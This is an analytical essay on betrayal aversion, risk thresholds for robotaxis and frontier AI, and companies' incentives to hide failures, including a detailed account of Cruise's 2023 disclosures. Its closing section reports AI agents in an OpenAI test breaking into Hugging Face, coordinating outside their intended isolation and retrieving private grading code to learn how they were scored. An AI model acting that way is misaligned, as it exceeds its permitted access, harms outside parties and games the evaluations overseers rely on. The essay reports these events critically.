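Evidence from Waymo also suggests that the feared shift of risk has not happened there. The UK government cites the company's research covering 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, which found 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would have had, 82% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. These figures are good evidence against the worry about pedestrians in general, but they are less informative about school buses, work zones and other unusual situations, because a serious weakness there would barely affect the average.

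The two sides disagree most clearly about a case that Koopman and Widen take from another researcher, in which automated vehicles kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Positive risk balance favours deployment because 900 fewer people die overall. Under Koopman's constraints, the company could not deploy the vehicles until it fixed the problem, and if that took a year, 900 more people would die than with immediate deployment.

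Koopman mainly answers that the public will not accept such a technology, so a company that insists on the net figure may save nobody. Koopman supports this prediction largely with thought experiments. The argument from fairness does not depend on it, since the 100 pedestrians have a complaint even if nobody protests. Regulators can often avoid the choice by restricting a system only where it drives badly, as California did when it closed freeways, but not city streets, to Waymo.

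Betrayal aversion would give people another reason to agree with Koopman, particularly about cars that break traffic laws. But someone without it could still accept every constraint on the list. Repeatedly running red lights is evidence that a car will cause deaths, and people can object to unfairly distributed risks without having trusted anyone.

### Thresholds for general-purpose AI

General-purpose AI systems have no equivalent of deaths per mile, but some researchers still want to state how much risk is too much. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give an example of a risk threshold: an AI system must not raise the probability of a certain amount of criminal damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They consider such thresholds more principled than the alternatives but too hard to evaluate reliably, so they recommend that developers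 use them mainly to help choose capability thresholds.

A capability threshold is a stated ability that, once a system has it, obliges the developer to add safeguards or hold the system back. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has two levels. A system with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, for example by giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological weapon, while one with "Critical" capability could open new routes. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High system, and also during development for a Critical one. The EU's AI Act uses a simpler proxy, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

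Testers can measure whether novices get further with a model than with a search engine, but turning the result into a probability of disaster requires several more estimates:

yearly risk = number of people who would try × chance that each succeeds because of the model × chance that the attack then causes mass harm

This approximation works only when the result is small. If each of the three estimates could be ten times too high or too low, the result could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 in either direction. A regulator with a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year could not tell whether a system with an estimated risk of 1 in a million met that limit. Past disasters are little help, because few are comparable and each new model can do things that earlier ones could not. Many copies of a model may also share a fault, in which case their failure probabilities cannot simply be multiplied together, as aircraft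 engineers do for independent systems.

The FAA exempts some emergency evacuation equipment from its usual failure analysis because evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate the odds. Instead, it requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability. A capability threshold also works without a probability. It requires a safeguard when testers observe a particular capability. But nobody knows how much risk remains once the safeguard is in place, so two developers could follow identical rules and expose the public to very different levels of danger.

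Capability thresholds also do little to protect people from being let down by a system they trusted. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An agent that leaks a customer database after promising to keep it private would fall far short of that, although its user might well feel betrayed. Because the thresholds concern what a system can do, a reliable model and a deceptive one with the same skills would reach the same thresholds.

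## Whether betrayal aversion should make thresholds stricter

The thresholds that regulators use for aircraft, nuclear plants and cars do not explicitly count a harm through broken trust as worse than the same harm from another cause. The argument that they should has three premises:

1. People suffer an added loss when something they trusted harms them.
2. Autonomous systems cause that added loss.
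3. Regulators should count it.

If all three are true, a system that only matches human safety does more harm overall than the humans it replaces, because each of its accidents is worse. The threshold should then require the system to be safer than humans.

### Who bears the added loss

The trust games give the first premise only limited support, because they measure what people give up to avoid a betrayal, which may differ from how much a betrayal hurts. When someone dies, the added loss falls on relatives and on people who read about the crash. Counting the relatives' loss seems reasonable. But if a regulator also counts the readers' loss, a death that makes national headlines weighs more than one that doesn't, and the permitted accident rate depends partly on how newspapers cover crashes.

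The second premise is doubtful as it stands, because people in the most direct experiment avoided a human adviser who might act against them but not an algorithm that might do the same. A narrower version, in which the added loss applies to only some of the deaths that autonomous systems cause, is easier to defend. If a company knows about a dangerous fault and keeps its cars on the road, for example, the victims have somebody to feel betrayed by.

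### Sunstein against Koehler and Gershoff

The third premise is the subject of an older dispute about airbags. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2010) argues in *Moral Heuristics and Risk* that much of everyday morality consists of simple rules that usually work well but fail in certain cases. In 2005, he had applied this idea to the rule that people should punish betrayals of trust and never reward them. The rule works well for babysitters and security guards, but Sunstein thinks it fails for airbags. In his view, people should choose an airbag if it lowers their total risk and reject it otherwise.

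Sunstein compares betrayal aversion to a famous error about probability. After reading about Linda, a former student activist, many people judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Koehler and Gershoff (2005), in *Betrayal aversion is reasonable*, reply that logic shows the judgment about Linda is wrong, but nothing comparable shows that people are wrong to mind a betrayal. They also argue that when an airbag kills someone, the harm extends beyond the death, because the victim's family may come to mistrust carmakers and safety agencies, and other people may feel more vulnerable. They concede that it would be unreasonable to accept any amount of risk to avoid betrayal, but they argue that accepting some extra risk need not be an error.

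Sunstein replies that people would have to be perfectly altruistic to put their own lives at greater risk to spare others this distress. He also argues that the defence is circular, because it justifies betrayal aversion by citing distress that exists only because people are averse to betrayal.

The point about altruism has less force against a regulator, whose job is to consider everyone. But a regulator would also have to consider the people who die because of efforts to avoid betrayal. In the smoke-alarm question, preventing one betrayal means losing 99 lives, and those people have families too. Concern for others could justify a small preference for avoiding betrayal, but hardly one that large.

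The charge of circularity is only partly right. A nervous flyer's fear is unpleasant even if it has no basis, and a regulator can count it as a harm without endorsing it. Some of the harm also goes beyond distress. If parents stop vaccinating their children after a scandal, some of the children will catch the disease, and a regulator would count those infections even if the betrayal cost B were zero. Still, the objection is a reason to consider another remedy. Where the aversion is the only source of the harm, reducing the aversion would reduce the harm, perhaps with fewer drawbacks than a stricter threshold.

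Sunstein also considered whether betrayal aversion might be a taste, like a preference for one colour of car, instead of a moral judgement. He suggested testing this by asking people to choose safety products for friends or family, and he expected nearly the same results as when they chose for themselves. Gershoff and Koehler's later experiments found that people were less averse to betrayal when choosing for somebody else. This suggests that part of the aversion is a dread that people feel less strongly on behalf of others. Regulators always choose for others, so the weaker aversion is probably more relevant to them.

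### Information and fear

A betrayal can also be evidence of future danger. Suppose a regulator believes that one robotaxi company in ten ignores known faults, and that crashes from known faults are ten times as common at those companies as at the rest. After one such crash, the probability that the company responsible is one of the careless ones is

(0.1 × 10) / (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.53

The regulator should now expect about three times as many of these crashes from that company as before. That is a good reason to investigate the company or suspend its permit, even for a regulator who ignores people's feelings. But the estimated accident rate already includes this danger, so adding a penalty for betrayal on the same grounds would count it twice. The evidence also concerns one company after a crash, so it does not justify a stricter limit for every company in advance.

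Another view is that regulators should correct public fears instead of basing rules on them. Risk graphics can weaken betrayal aversion, and they cost much less than years of delay. But a persuasive message about vaccines did not weaken it, and if officials dismiss people who remain uneasy after an information campaign, they may lose those people's trust.

Someone who avoids robotaxis because they overestimate how often the cars crash has made a factual error, and a stricter threshold would be a poor way to correct it. Another person may know and believe the crash figures but still mind a death more when a company's broken promise caused it. This is a preference, and only this kind of aversion has a good claim to count in a threshold. No experiment has measured it for robotaxis.

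### What the numbers would permit

Suppose that a regulator accepts all three premises and counts each death caused by an autonomous system as 1 + b ordinary deaths. The system does no more weighted harm than human drivers if

permitted rate = human rate / (1 + b)

The table applies this to an illustrative human rate of 12 deaths per billion miles, using values of b from the trust games, and compares the results with the survey factor of four to five.

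| Basis of the threshold | Divide the human rate by | Permitted deaths per billion miles |
|---|---|---|
| Equal safety | 1 | 12 |
| b = 0.10, typical of later trust games | 1.10 | 10.9 |
| b = 0.33, from the six-country study | 1.33 | 9.0 |
| Surveys, lower figure | 4 | 3.0 |
| Surveys, higher figure | 5 | 2.4 |

Even the larger trust-game value of b, 0.33, is only about a tenth of the b needed to produce the survey factors. The gap looks smaller in deaths, since a b of 0.33 lowers the limit by 3 deaths per billion miles and the survey factors lower it by 9 to 9.6. The two comparisons differ because each further reduction of the same size requires a larger increase in b.

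An adjustment of this size is also hard to distinguish from other changes in the threshold. NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, puts the American road death rate at 11.9 per billion miles in 2024 and 11.0 in 2025. Any threshold tied to human driving therefore became about 8% stricter in one year, nearly as much as the 9% that a b of 0.10 would add.

The formula also counts every death caused by a machine as a betrayal and no death caused by a human as one. If half of the machine's deaths and a fifth of the human ones involve a betrayal, the limit is

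12 × (1 + 0.2 × 0.33) / (1 + 0.5 × 0.33) ≈ 11.0

The two shares are invented, but any realistic pair would bring the limit closer to equal safety, as long as betrayals are more common with machines than with human drivers.

A stronger reason to be careful with the 0.33 is that the betrayal cost may not stay in proportion as the stake grows from $7 in a trust game to a life. It could be a roughly fixed amount of resentment, which would be trivial beside a death, or it could grow faster than the stake, as the smoke-alarm choices would suggest if they measure betrayal aversion at all. The trust-game figure is useful mainly as an example of what a moderate betrayal cost would do.

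Even a moderate adjustment for betrayal aversion can lead to more deaths. A car that kills 10 people per billion miles fails a limit of 9, although it would save two lives per billion miles if it replaced human drivers. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year. If such cars could cover a tenth of that, keeping them off the road would result in about 660 more deaths a year, while sparing other families the added pain of betrayal.

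Betrayal aversion of this size cannot justify a factor of four or five, but such a factor could still be right for other reasons. *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (Conner, 2026) argues for treating driverless cars like aviation without relying on betrayal aversion. In a typical year, about 40,000 people die on roads in the United States and almost no passengers die on commercial flights. Conner attributes the difference to what leaders decide is "safe enough", not to driving being inherently more dangerous. If companies can reach a much lower death rate at reasonable cost, regulators can require it whether or not anyone feels betrayed.

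### The cost of waiting

The formula compares two accident rates at a single moment, but autonomous cars improve, partly because companies learn from having them on the road. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves simulated this process in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017). In one scenario, American consumers can buy autonomous cars from 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver. The cars are about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of all miles after 40 years. In the other scenario, regulators insist on near perfection, so the cars arrive in 2040 and reach the same share of miles in 30 years.

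By 2070, the early launch has saved 1.1 million lives and the late one 580,000, a difference of 520,000, or more than 10,000 lives a year on average over the half-century. These are two of 500 scenarios. The early launch saved more lives in the long term in all of them, and in the short term in most.

RAND's researchers compared policies that would allow autonomous vehicles on the road once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than human drivers. The 75% requirement, equivalent to a safety factor of four, is close to what survey respondents want. According to passages from the study quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, the 10% requirement could prevent thousands more deaths than the stricter ones over 15 years, and possibly hundreds of thousands more over 30.

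A threshold based on a b of 0.33 would require a 25% improvement, which RAND's comparison did not include. If accident rates fell by a steady percentage each year in the early scenario, the cars would go from 10% to 25% safer in little more than a year, but would need almost nine years to become 75% safer. The delay would be longer if the cars improved more slowly while awaiting approval. On these assumptions, delay is a serious objection to thresholds as strict as surveys suggest, but a much weaker objection to a modest allowance for betrayal.

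The simulation depends heavily on the assumption that the cars' safety improves faster when they are widely used. If companies can learn as much from small supervised fleets or computer simulations, waiting does less harm. Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles, when the study came out. RAND disclosed this and stated that neither he nor his employers had influenced the report.

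A newer estimate, from surgeons in Toronto, uses Waymo's record. The lead author, Armaan Malhotra, was surprised by how sensitive the results were to the rate of adoption (Howe interviewed him in *Will self-driving cars slash traffic injuries?*). In the least optimistic case, autonomous cars cover 1% of American miles and cut the risk of injury by 50%, which would prevent about 67,000 injuries over a decade. In the most optimistic, they cover 10% of miles by 2035 and cut the risk by 80%, which would prevent more than a million (both totals are from Scimex's *Self-driving cars could help avoid traffic injuries*). The higher adoption multiplies the benefit by about 10, and the larger cut in risk multiplies it by only about 1.6.

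These forecasts are imprecise. JAMA Surgery's *Forecasting the impact of fully automated vehicle adoption* notes that even the best case stayed within the margin of error of the forecast without autonomous cars. The benefits so far are smaller but better documented. Waymo estimates that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes over 270 million miles than human drivers would have been. A regulator who had kept them off the road would have given up most of that benefit, assuming the passengers would otherwise have travelled with human drivers.

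A stricter threshold leads to more deaths only if it excludes cars that are safer than human drivers. A threshold of four to five times as safe might exclude Waymo, depending on which crashes the regulator counts. The company's own figures imply a factor of 5.6 for injury crashes. But *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, a factor of only 3.1. Waymo would therefore meet the threshold if the regulator counted injury crashes, but not if it counted all crashes serious enough to report. It would meet a threshold of 1.33 on either measure, though a newer competitor might not.

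### If a scandal comes early

The main reply to RAND is that a bad crash soon after launch could delay the technology longer than caution would. RAND's researchers take this seriously. In Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*, Groves warned that an unprepared public might put the technology "on ice for 20 years". Kalra thought the best time to launch was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". On this view, regulators should be strict about betrayals because public anger has consequences, even if the anger deserves no weight in itself.

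RAND's own figures show how likely a disaster would have to be. If a scandal stopped an early launch for 20 years, the cars would return in 2040, and the result would be roughly the late scenario, so little would have been lost by trying. Now suppose that a scandal would destroy the entire benefit up to 2070 and that a late launch carries no such risk. If q is the probability of the scandal, the two policies save the same number of lives on average when

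1.1 million × (1 − q) = 580,000

This gives a q of about 47%. Anyone who thinks a ruinous scandal is less likely than that should still favour the early launch, unless they are unusually cautious about the worst case.

Serious crashes have so far harmed individual companies more than the robotaxi industry as a whole. Robotaxi services kept expanding despite the fear that followed in 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian. In San Francisco in 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi ran over the pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her along the street as it tried to pull over. Cruise later closed its robotaxi business, while its competitors kept operating.

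A stricter threshold also might not prevent a backlash. In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman says the public judges each robotaxi crash by whether a human driver would have avoided it. In the Cruise case, a human might also have failed to brake in time, but any reasonable driver would have remembered running somebody over and stayed put. Koopman imagines robotaxis that are 1,000 times safer than human drivers but kill only in horrific ways that no human driver would. Those cars would pass every threshold in the table, and the public might still reject them.

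If Koopman is right, a regulator who wants to avoid a scandal should forbid the kinds of failure that people find unforgivable and worry less about the permitted failure rate. A stricter threshold could still be worthwhile if it reassured enough people to ride, since the Toronto estimate depends so much on adoption. But there is little evidence that it would, and Waymo's low crash rate has not reassured most Americans so far.

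### Alternatives to a stricter number

A regulator could make companies pay for the added loss from betrayal instead of keeping their cars off the road. If society values preventing a death at $10 million, a b of 0.33 adds $3.3 million per death, on top of ordinary damages. For a car that kills 10 people per billion miles, the extra charge is 3.3 cents a mile. The company could keep operating, which would still save two lives per billion miles, and it would have a reason to make its cars safer. But the money can't help the people who died, and many people would see the charge as a fee for killing. Sunstein regards the general objection to paying for permission to do wrong as another rule that misfires when the harm is a by-product of something useful. The objection is harder to dismiss when a company knew about a fault, and in that case a penalty or suspension would fit better than a fixed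 charge.

**Independent testing.** Much of the resistance to self-driving cars comes from doubt about the stated odds. If people distrust whoever reports the results, a stricter limit does not remove that doubt, but testing by outsiders could. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) sets out a method for judging how a vehicle behaves in traffic before companies deploy it widely. Behavioural tests are necessary because test fleets might need tens or hundreds of years to prove their safety by mileage alone, as Kalra and Paddock calculate in *Driving to Safety*. A stricter limit requires even more driving. Showing with 95% confidence that a fleet kills fewer than 12 people per billion miles takes 250 million miles without a death. For a limit of 2.4, it takes 1.25 billion miles, more than four times the distance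 that Waymo had driven by June 2026.

Passengers who especially dislike the thought of betrayal can take a different taxi, so a regulator need not impose their preference on everyone else. Pedestrians can't opt out, but they may never have thought about the company, while passengers have entrusted themselves to it. The people most likely to feel betrayed are therefore often those who could have refused, and pedestrians have a stronger complaint about fairness than about broken trust. A city can give pedestrians some say by holding a vote on whether to allow driverless taxis, though those who vote against them will still face the risk if they lose.

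A company that states its residual risk honestly makes fewer promises it could break. Koopman wants the industry to stop relying on the claim that its cars are safer than human drivers, and to be open about running an immature technology on public roads. The industry could publish the number of serious crashes it expects in the coming year and let independent researchers check the forecast. This would have far smaller downsides than years of delay, and it would directly address broken promises.

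The way a company states a risk might matter more than it should. Sunstein compares two companies with ten million customers each. One knows its product will kill ten of them, and the other knows its product carries a one in a million risk of death. The expected number of deaths is the same, but he predicts that people would punish the first company more severely because it seems to have caused deaths knowingly. He had no data on this, but it would be easy to test with robotaxis. If he is right, a frank forecast could make people feel less betrayed by a fatal crash but angrier that the company had expected it.

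## When it pays a developer to hide a failure

A developer whose system has failed must decide what to tell the public and the regulator. Concealment means hiding or misdescribing a failure they would want to know about. Betrayal aversion could make concealment more tempting if people mainly resent the failure itself, because admitting it would then do the developer more harm. If people mainly resent the cover-up, concealment becomes riskier and so less tempting.

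### The cost of admitting and the cost of being caught

Suppose that admitting a failure costs the developer D in compensation, penalties and lost customers. Hiding it costs nothing unless somebody finds out, in which case the cost is H. If the chance of discovery is q, hiding costs q × H on average. A developer that cares only about money will therefore hide the failure when

q < D / H

If D is 100 and H is 300, the developer gains by hiding the failure when the chance of discovery is below one third. The table shows how this limit changes when betrayal aversion raises the costs.

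| What betrayal aversion raises | D | H | Hiding pays if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 300 | 0.33 |
| Only the cost of admitting the failure | 150 | 300 | 0.50 |
| Both costs by half | 150 | 450 | 0.33 |
| Only the cost of being caught | 100 | 450 | 0.22 |
| The cost of the failure itself, by 50 | 150 | 350 | 0.43 |

The last row is the most realistic if people resent the failure itself, since they will resent it whether the company admits it or a journalist discovers it. In that case H is the cost of the failure plus an extra penalty C for the cover-up, and the limit is

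D / (D + C)

Betrayal aversion then makes developers more honest only if it raises C by a larger percentage than it raises D. If D rises from 100 to 150, C has to rise from 200 to more than 300.

The chance of discovery depends partly on how many people know about the failure. If 100 employees know and each independently has a 1% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep that chance below one third, each employee's chance would have to be about 0.4% or less. Real employees influence each other, so the exact figures mean little, but hiding a failure that many people know about is unlikely to benefit the developer. A hidden fault may also go unrepaired and injure somebody else, which raises both q and H.

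### What experiments say about D and H

Little experimental evidence compares an admitted failure with the same failure discovered later. In the fairly similar *AI-washing* experiment, a firm's open use of AI added 0.69 points to feelings of betrayal, and keeping that use secret added another 0.45. If costs were proportional to these ratings, D/H would be 0.69/1.14, or about 0.61, and hiding would pay unless discovery was quite likely. But using AI is not a failure, and nobody knows how many customers a firm loses for each point on the scale.

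Research on apologies is mostly about how to admit a mistake, not whether to. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), 162 people recruited online compared chatbot responses that each contained an error (a biased statement, a fabrication or a factual mistake), an apology and a correction. Participants generally preferred apologies that explained the error to rote or empathic ones, although this varied with the context and the person. In *AI Apology* (2024), Harland, Dazeley and colleagues review the wider research and suggest that people may find a system more trustworthy if it apologises. A good explanation might therefore lower D. However, participants in the chatbot study always saw the error, so their answers are not evidence about failures that the developer could have kept secret.

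People's reactions also depend on what the explanation says. In the military simulation by Kox and colleagues, participants thought better of a guide that blamed a weak sensor for an explosion, and worse of one that admitted taking a risk to save time. If people react to companies in the same way, D is low for honest errors and high for deliberate trade-offs. Developers would then be most tempted to hide failures caused by deliberate trade-offs, which the public has most reason to know about.

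An apology from the machine is also a poor substitute for disclosure by the company. *On the moral permissibility of robot apologies* (Kureha, 2023) sets out the argument that apologising robots may lead people to hold the wrong party responsible. A chatbot's apology costs its developer almost nothing, and a user who accepts it may never ask why the company released a faulty system.

An experiment could measure the penalties for reporting a failure and for hiding one. Participants would all read about the same robotaxi crash, but some would learn that the company reported the cause the next day, and others that a journalist uncovered it six months later. The researchers would also vary whether the company had promised exceptional safety. If the promise raised the penalty for a reported crash by a larger percentage than the penalty for a hidden one, betrayal aversion would be making concealment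 more attractive.

### When juries punish secrecy

Court cases suggest that H can be several times D. American juries can award punitive damages, which punish the defendant on top of compensating the victim. Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, write that perhaps the greatest risk factor for such awards is a manufacturer hiding a known problem or failing to act on one. They give the example of Roundup, a weedkiller they describe as one of the least toxic on the market. A jury awarded a groundskeeper with cancer $289 million, including $250 million in punitive damages. Marchant and Bazzi attribute this to outrage at claims that the manufacturer, Monsanto, had hidden evidence of risk.

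If Monsanto would have paid only the other $39 million without those claims, the ratio of D to H is 39/289, or 0.13, and hiding would pay only if the chance of discovery was below 13%. This is probably too low as a general estimate, because Marchant and Bazzi chose striking cases and courts often reduce large awards. In another Roundup case, the judge cut a $2 billion verdict to $86 million. Successful cover-ups also never reach a jury, so we can't tell from lawsuits how often hiding pays. But one large award can attract more plaintiffs, and the ratio leaves out the cost of their suits. The number of Roundup suits rose from 5,000 to over 13,000 in the months after the first verdicts.

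Marchant and Bazzi also connect punitive damages to betrayal aversion, citing research in which mock jurors' awards against makers of safety products depended on their outrage at the betrayal, not on how much harm the product did. Like Shariff and colleagues, they expect advertised safety to make a crash look like a broken promise, but they add that makers of self-driving cars need such advertising to win public acceptance. In the model, this advertising raises D, so a company that has advertised its safety may have more reason to hide its first bad crash.

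In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held Tesla partly responsible in *Benavides v. Tesla* for a 2019 crash in Florida that killed a young woman and seriously injured her boyfriend. The driver was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software, and had reached for a dropped phone. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of withholding data that the car had sent to the company after the crash. Their expert recovered the data from the car's computer. Tesla said it had been unable to find the data and denied hiding anything on purpose.

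The jury found Tesla one-third at fault, making it liable for about $43 million of the compensation, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla's total liability was 5.7 times its share of the compensation. But the plaintiffs also attacked Autopilot's design and Tesla's promotion of it, and it is unclear from the verdict how much of the punishment, if any, was for the missing data. The case is also an imperfect guide to autonomous systems, because Autopilot requires the driver to supervise.

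### How betrayal aversion can improve behaviour

Betrayal aversion may also prevent some failures. Aimone and Houser (2011), in *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion*, tested whether partners in a trust game behave better when they know an investor could find out about a betrayal. An investor could split $10 evenly with a partner or trust the partner to divide $30. The partner then chose between an even split of $15 each and a selfish split that left the investor with $2.

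As in the researchers' other experiment, random payments kept some investors from finding out what their own partner had done. Partners chose the selfish split 66.3% of the time when they did not know about this arrangement and 85.3% of the time when everyone knew. They stood to gain the same amount in both cases, and nobody could punish them. Aimone and Houser conclude that some partners held back to spare investors the additional pain of learning about a betrayal.

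The difference determined whether trusting was worthwhile. An investor who trusted received $6.38 on average when 66.3% of partners chose the selfish split, more than the safe $5, but $3.91 when 85.3% did. When only the investors knew about the random payments, 92% of them trusted, compared with 58.8% when the partners knew too.

One weakness of the experiment is that its two versions differed in more than what the investor would learn. With random payments, a selfish partner no longer took money from one particular investor, which may have eased the partner's conscience regardless of what the investor would learn. For the new version, the researchers also put both groups in the same room and read both sets of instructions aloud.

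The result suggests that a developer who expects users to feel betrayed may take more care, even without the threat of a fine. But the developer could also hide a failure for the same reason, since users who never find out cannot feel betrayed. People at a company may also feel less guilt than a student in a laboratory, especially if those who made the decision never meet the people it harmed.

### What Cruise told its regulators

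Official documents describe in unusual detail what one developer disclosed after a serious crash. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a San Francisco pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her and stopped. The robotaxi's detection system did not register that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour, according to the *Order of Suspension* (2023) from the California DMV, the state agency that issues permits for driverless cars.

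In January 2024, Cruise (2024) published an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and its parent company, General Motors, had hired. The first news reports blamed the robotaxi and did not mention that a Nissan had hit the pedestrian first. Cruise had a video of that first collision, and its executives, who felt "under siege", concentrated on correcting the story. When the press office issued its first statement, shortly before 1 a.m., it did not know that the robotaxi had dragged the pedestrian. An engineer told colleagues about the dragging at 3:45 a.m. in the company's emergency chat channel. Yet well into that afternoon, Cruise was still showing journalists a video that ended before the dragging.

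More than 100 Cruise employees had received information about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself", so its staff did not mention the dragging unless somebody asked. What officials learned therefore depended partly on whether the internet connection was good enough to show the video clearly.

| Agency | What it received on 3 October | When it received a full account |
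|---|---|---|
| San Francisco police, fire and transport agencies | Full video and a discussion of the dragging | 3 October |
| NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator | Full video, but a written report that omitted the dragging | In writing, 3 November |
| California DMV | Video that, according to the DMV, ended at the first stop | Full video, 13 October |
| California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services | Phone call describing only an immediate stop | Full video, 19 October |

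Some of this is disputed. Cruise employees told Quinn Emanuel that they had played the DMV the full video, though perhaps with connection problems, and a forensic review could not establish which version the DMV saw. They also said that the California Public Utilities Commission had declined an offer to see it. A commission official swore that Cruise had made them no such offer and had sent the video only in response to a formal request. This does not quite contradict Cruise's account, because Cruise's phone call on 3 October was with another member of the commission's staff.

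The written reports are harder to excuse, because a bad connection cannot explain what they left out. Companies had to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise omitted the dragging from its reports of 3 and 11 October and first described it on 3 November. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had made a paralegal mainly responsible for these reports, with little supervision from its lawyers.

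Quinn Emanuel found no proof that employees had set out to mislead regulators. The firm thought it implausible that they would send the full video to one agency while trying to hide the same facts from another. But it found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV did not notice the dragging. It had not interviewed any of the regulators. In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The admission concerns that record, so it does not prove that every omission was deliberate, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that Cruise had merely been careless.

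### What the omissions cost Cruise

The DMV suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October 2023 on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. The same day, Cruise claimed in a blog post that it had "proactively shared information" with regulators, including the full video. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner’s and Assigned Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling* (2023) called this claim misleading, because Cruise had withheld the full facts from the commission for 15 days.

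Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and, a month after the crash, recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, as Chapman (2024) reported in *NHTSA: Cruise to pay $1.5M penalty*. Much of its senior leadership left in December. The company also paid three penalties connected with its disclosures:

- $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission
- $1.5 million to NHTSA
- $500,000 to settle the criminal charge

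The smallest penalty was $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 a day for 15 days, according to Claims Journal (2024). Cruise had offered $75,000, and the California Public Utilities Commission asked it in a ruling to explain why it should not pay the larger sum. Local News Matters reported that at a hearing the judge, Robert Mason, compared Cruise to Eddie Haskell, a television character who misleads people by smiling and telling half the truth. The commission nevertheless declined to order an independent investigation. The settlement with the pedestrian was $8 million according to SFist (2024) and roughly $10 million according to *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026).

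The three penalties add up to about $2.1 million. Suppose the $8 million settlement was the whole cost of the crash, and the penalties were the only extra cost of hiding part of it. Then D is 8 and H is 10.1, so hiding would have paid unless the chance of discovery was above 79%. Fines of this size do little by themselves to discourage concealment.

Losing the permit was probably a much stronger deterrent, but it is unclear how much the omissions contributed to that loss. The DMV might have suspended Cruise for the dragging alone, since it considered the cars unsafe. A prompt and full account might have led to a shorter suspension or a restricted permit. The DMV complained that the omission had made it harder to evaluate the cars in time.

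The closure of the robotaxi business also cannot be attributed simply to the concealment. GM (2024) announced in December that it would stop funding the work, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The crash 14 months earlier had presumably made expansion slower and more expensive, but GM might have reached the same decision without it.

Cruise's behaviour makes little sense as a calculated gamble. Dozens of employees knew the facts, several city agencies had seen the video, and the regulators were likely to talk to each other, which is how the DMV found out. A developer following the model would have put q close to 1 and disclosed everything. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, weak coordination and an adversarial attitude to regulators. The executives also seem to have been so worried about being unfairly blamed for the first collision that they gave little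 thought to the blame they deserved for the second. This is consistent with a high D leading to concealment, even if nobody calculated the odds.

Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for cooperating later, including for publishing the Quinn Emanuel findings and removing the employees it held responsible. The U.S. Department of Justice agreed not to pursue the charge if the company met its obligations for three years. Such leniency encourages a company that has hidden a failure to disclose it, but it also lowers H for a company that is still deciding whether to hide one.

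### Failures and secrets at AI laboratories

AI laboratories face similar choices, but some of their failures happen inside their own systems, where outsiders are less likely to notice. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. They had coordinated through a message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated.

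OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Its account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026), also describes events on 19 July, when five agents ran commands on the company's research computers and retrieved private grading code. The break-in had an outside victim that might have discovered it anyway, so OpenAI had little to gain from hiding it. The events on its own computers would have been easier to hide, so disclosing them is better evidence of openness. However, METR was investigating, and the company may have expected them to become public anyway.

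California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The lawsuit is a cost of the failure itself, and other developers may conclude that admitting a failure leads to court. But the state could presumably have sued over a hidden break-in too, and added the concealment to its complaint. The suit is therefore most like the last row of the table, where both costs rise by the same amount and hiding becomes somewhat more attractive.

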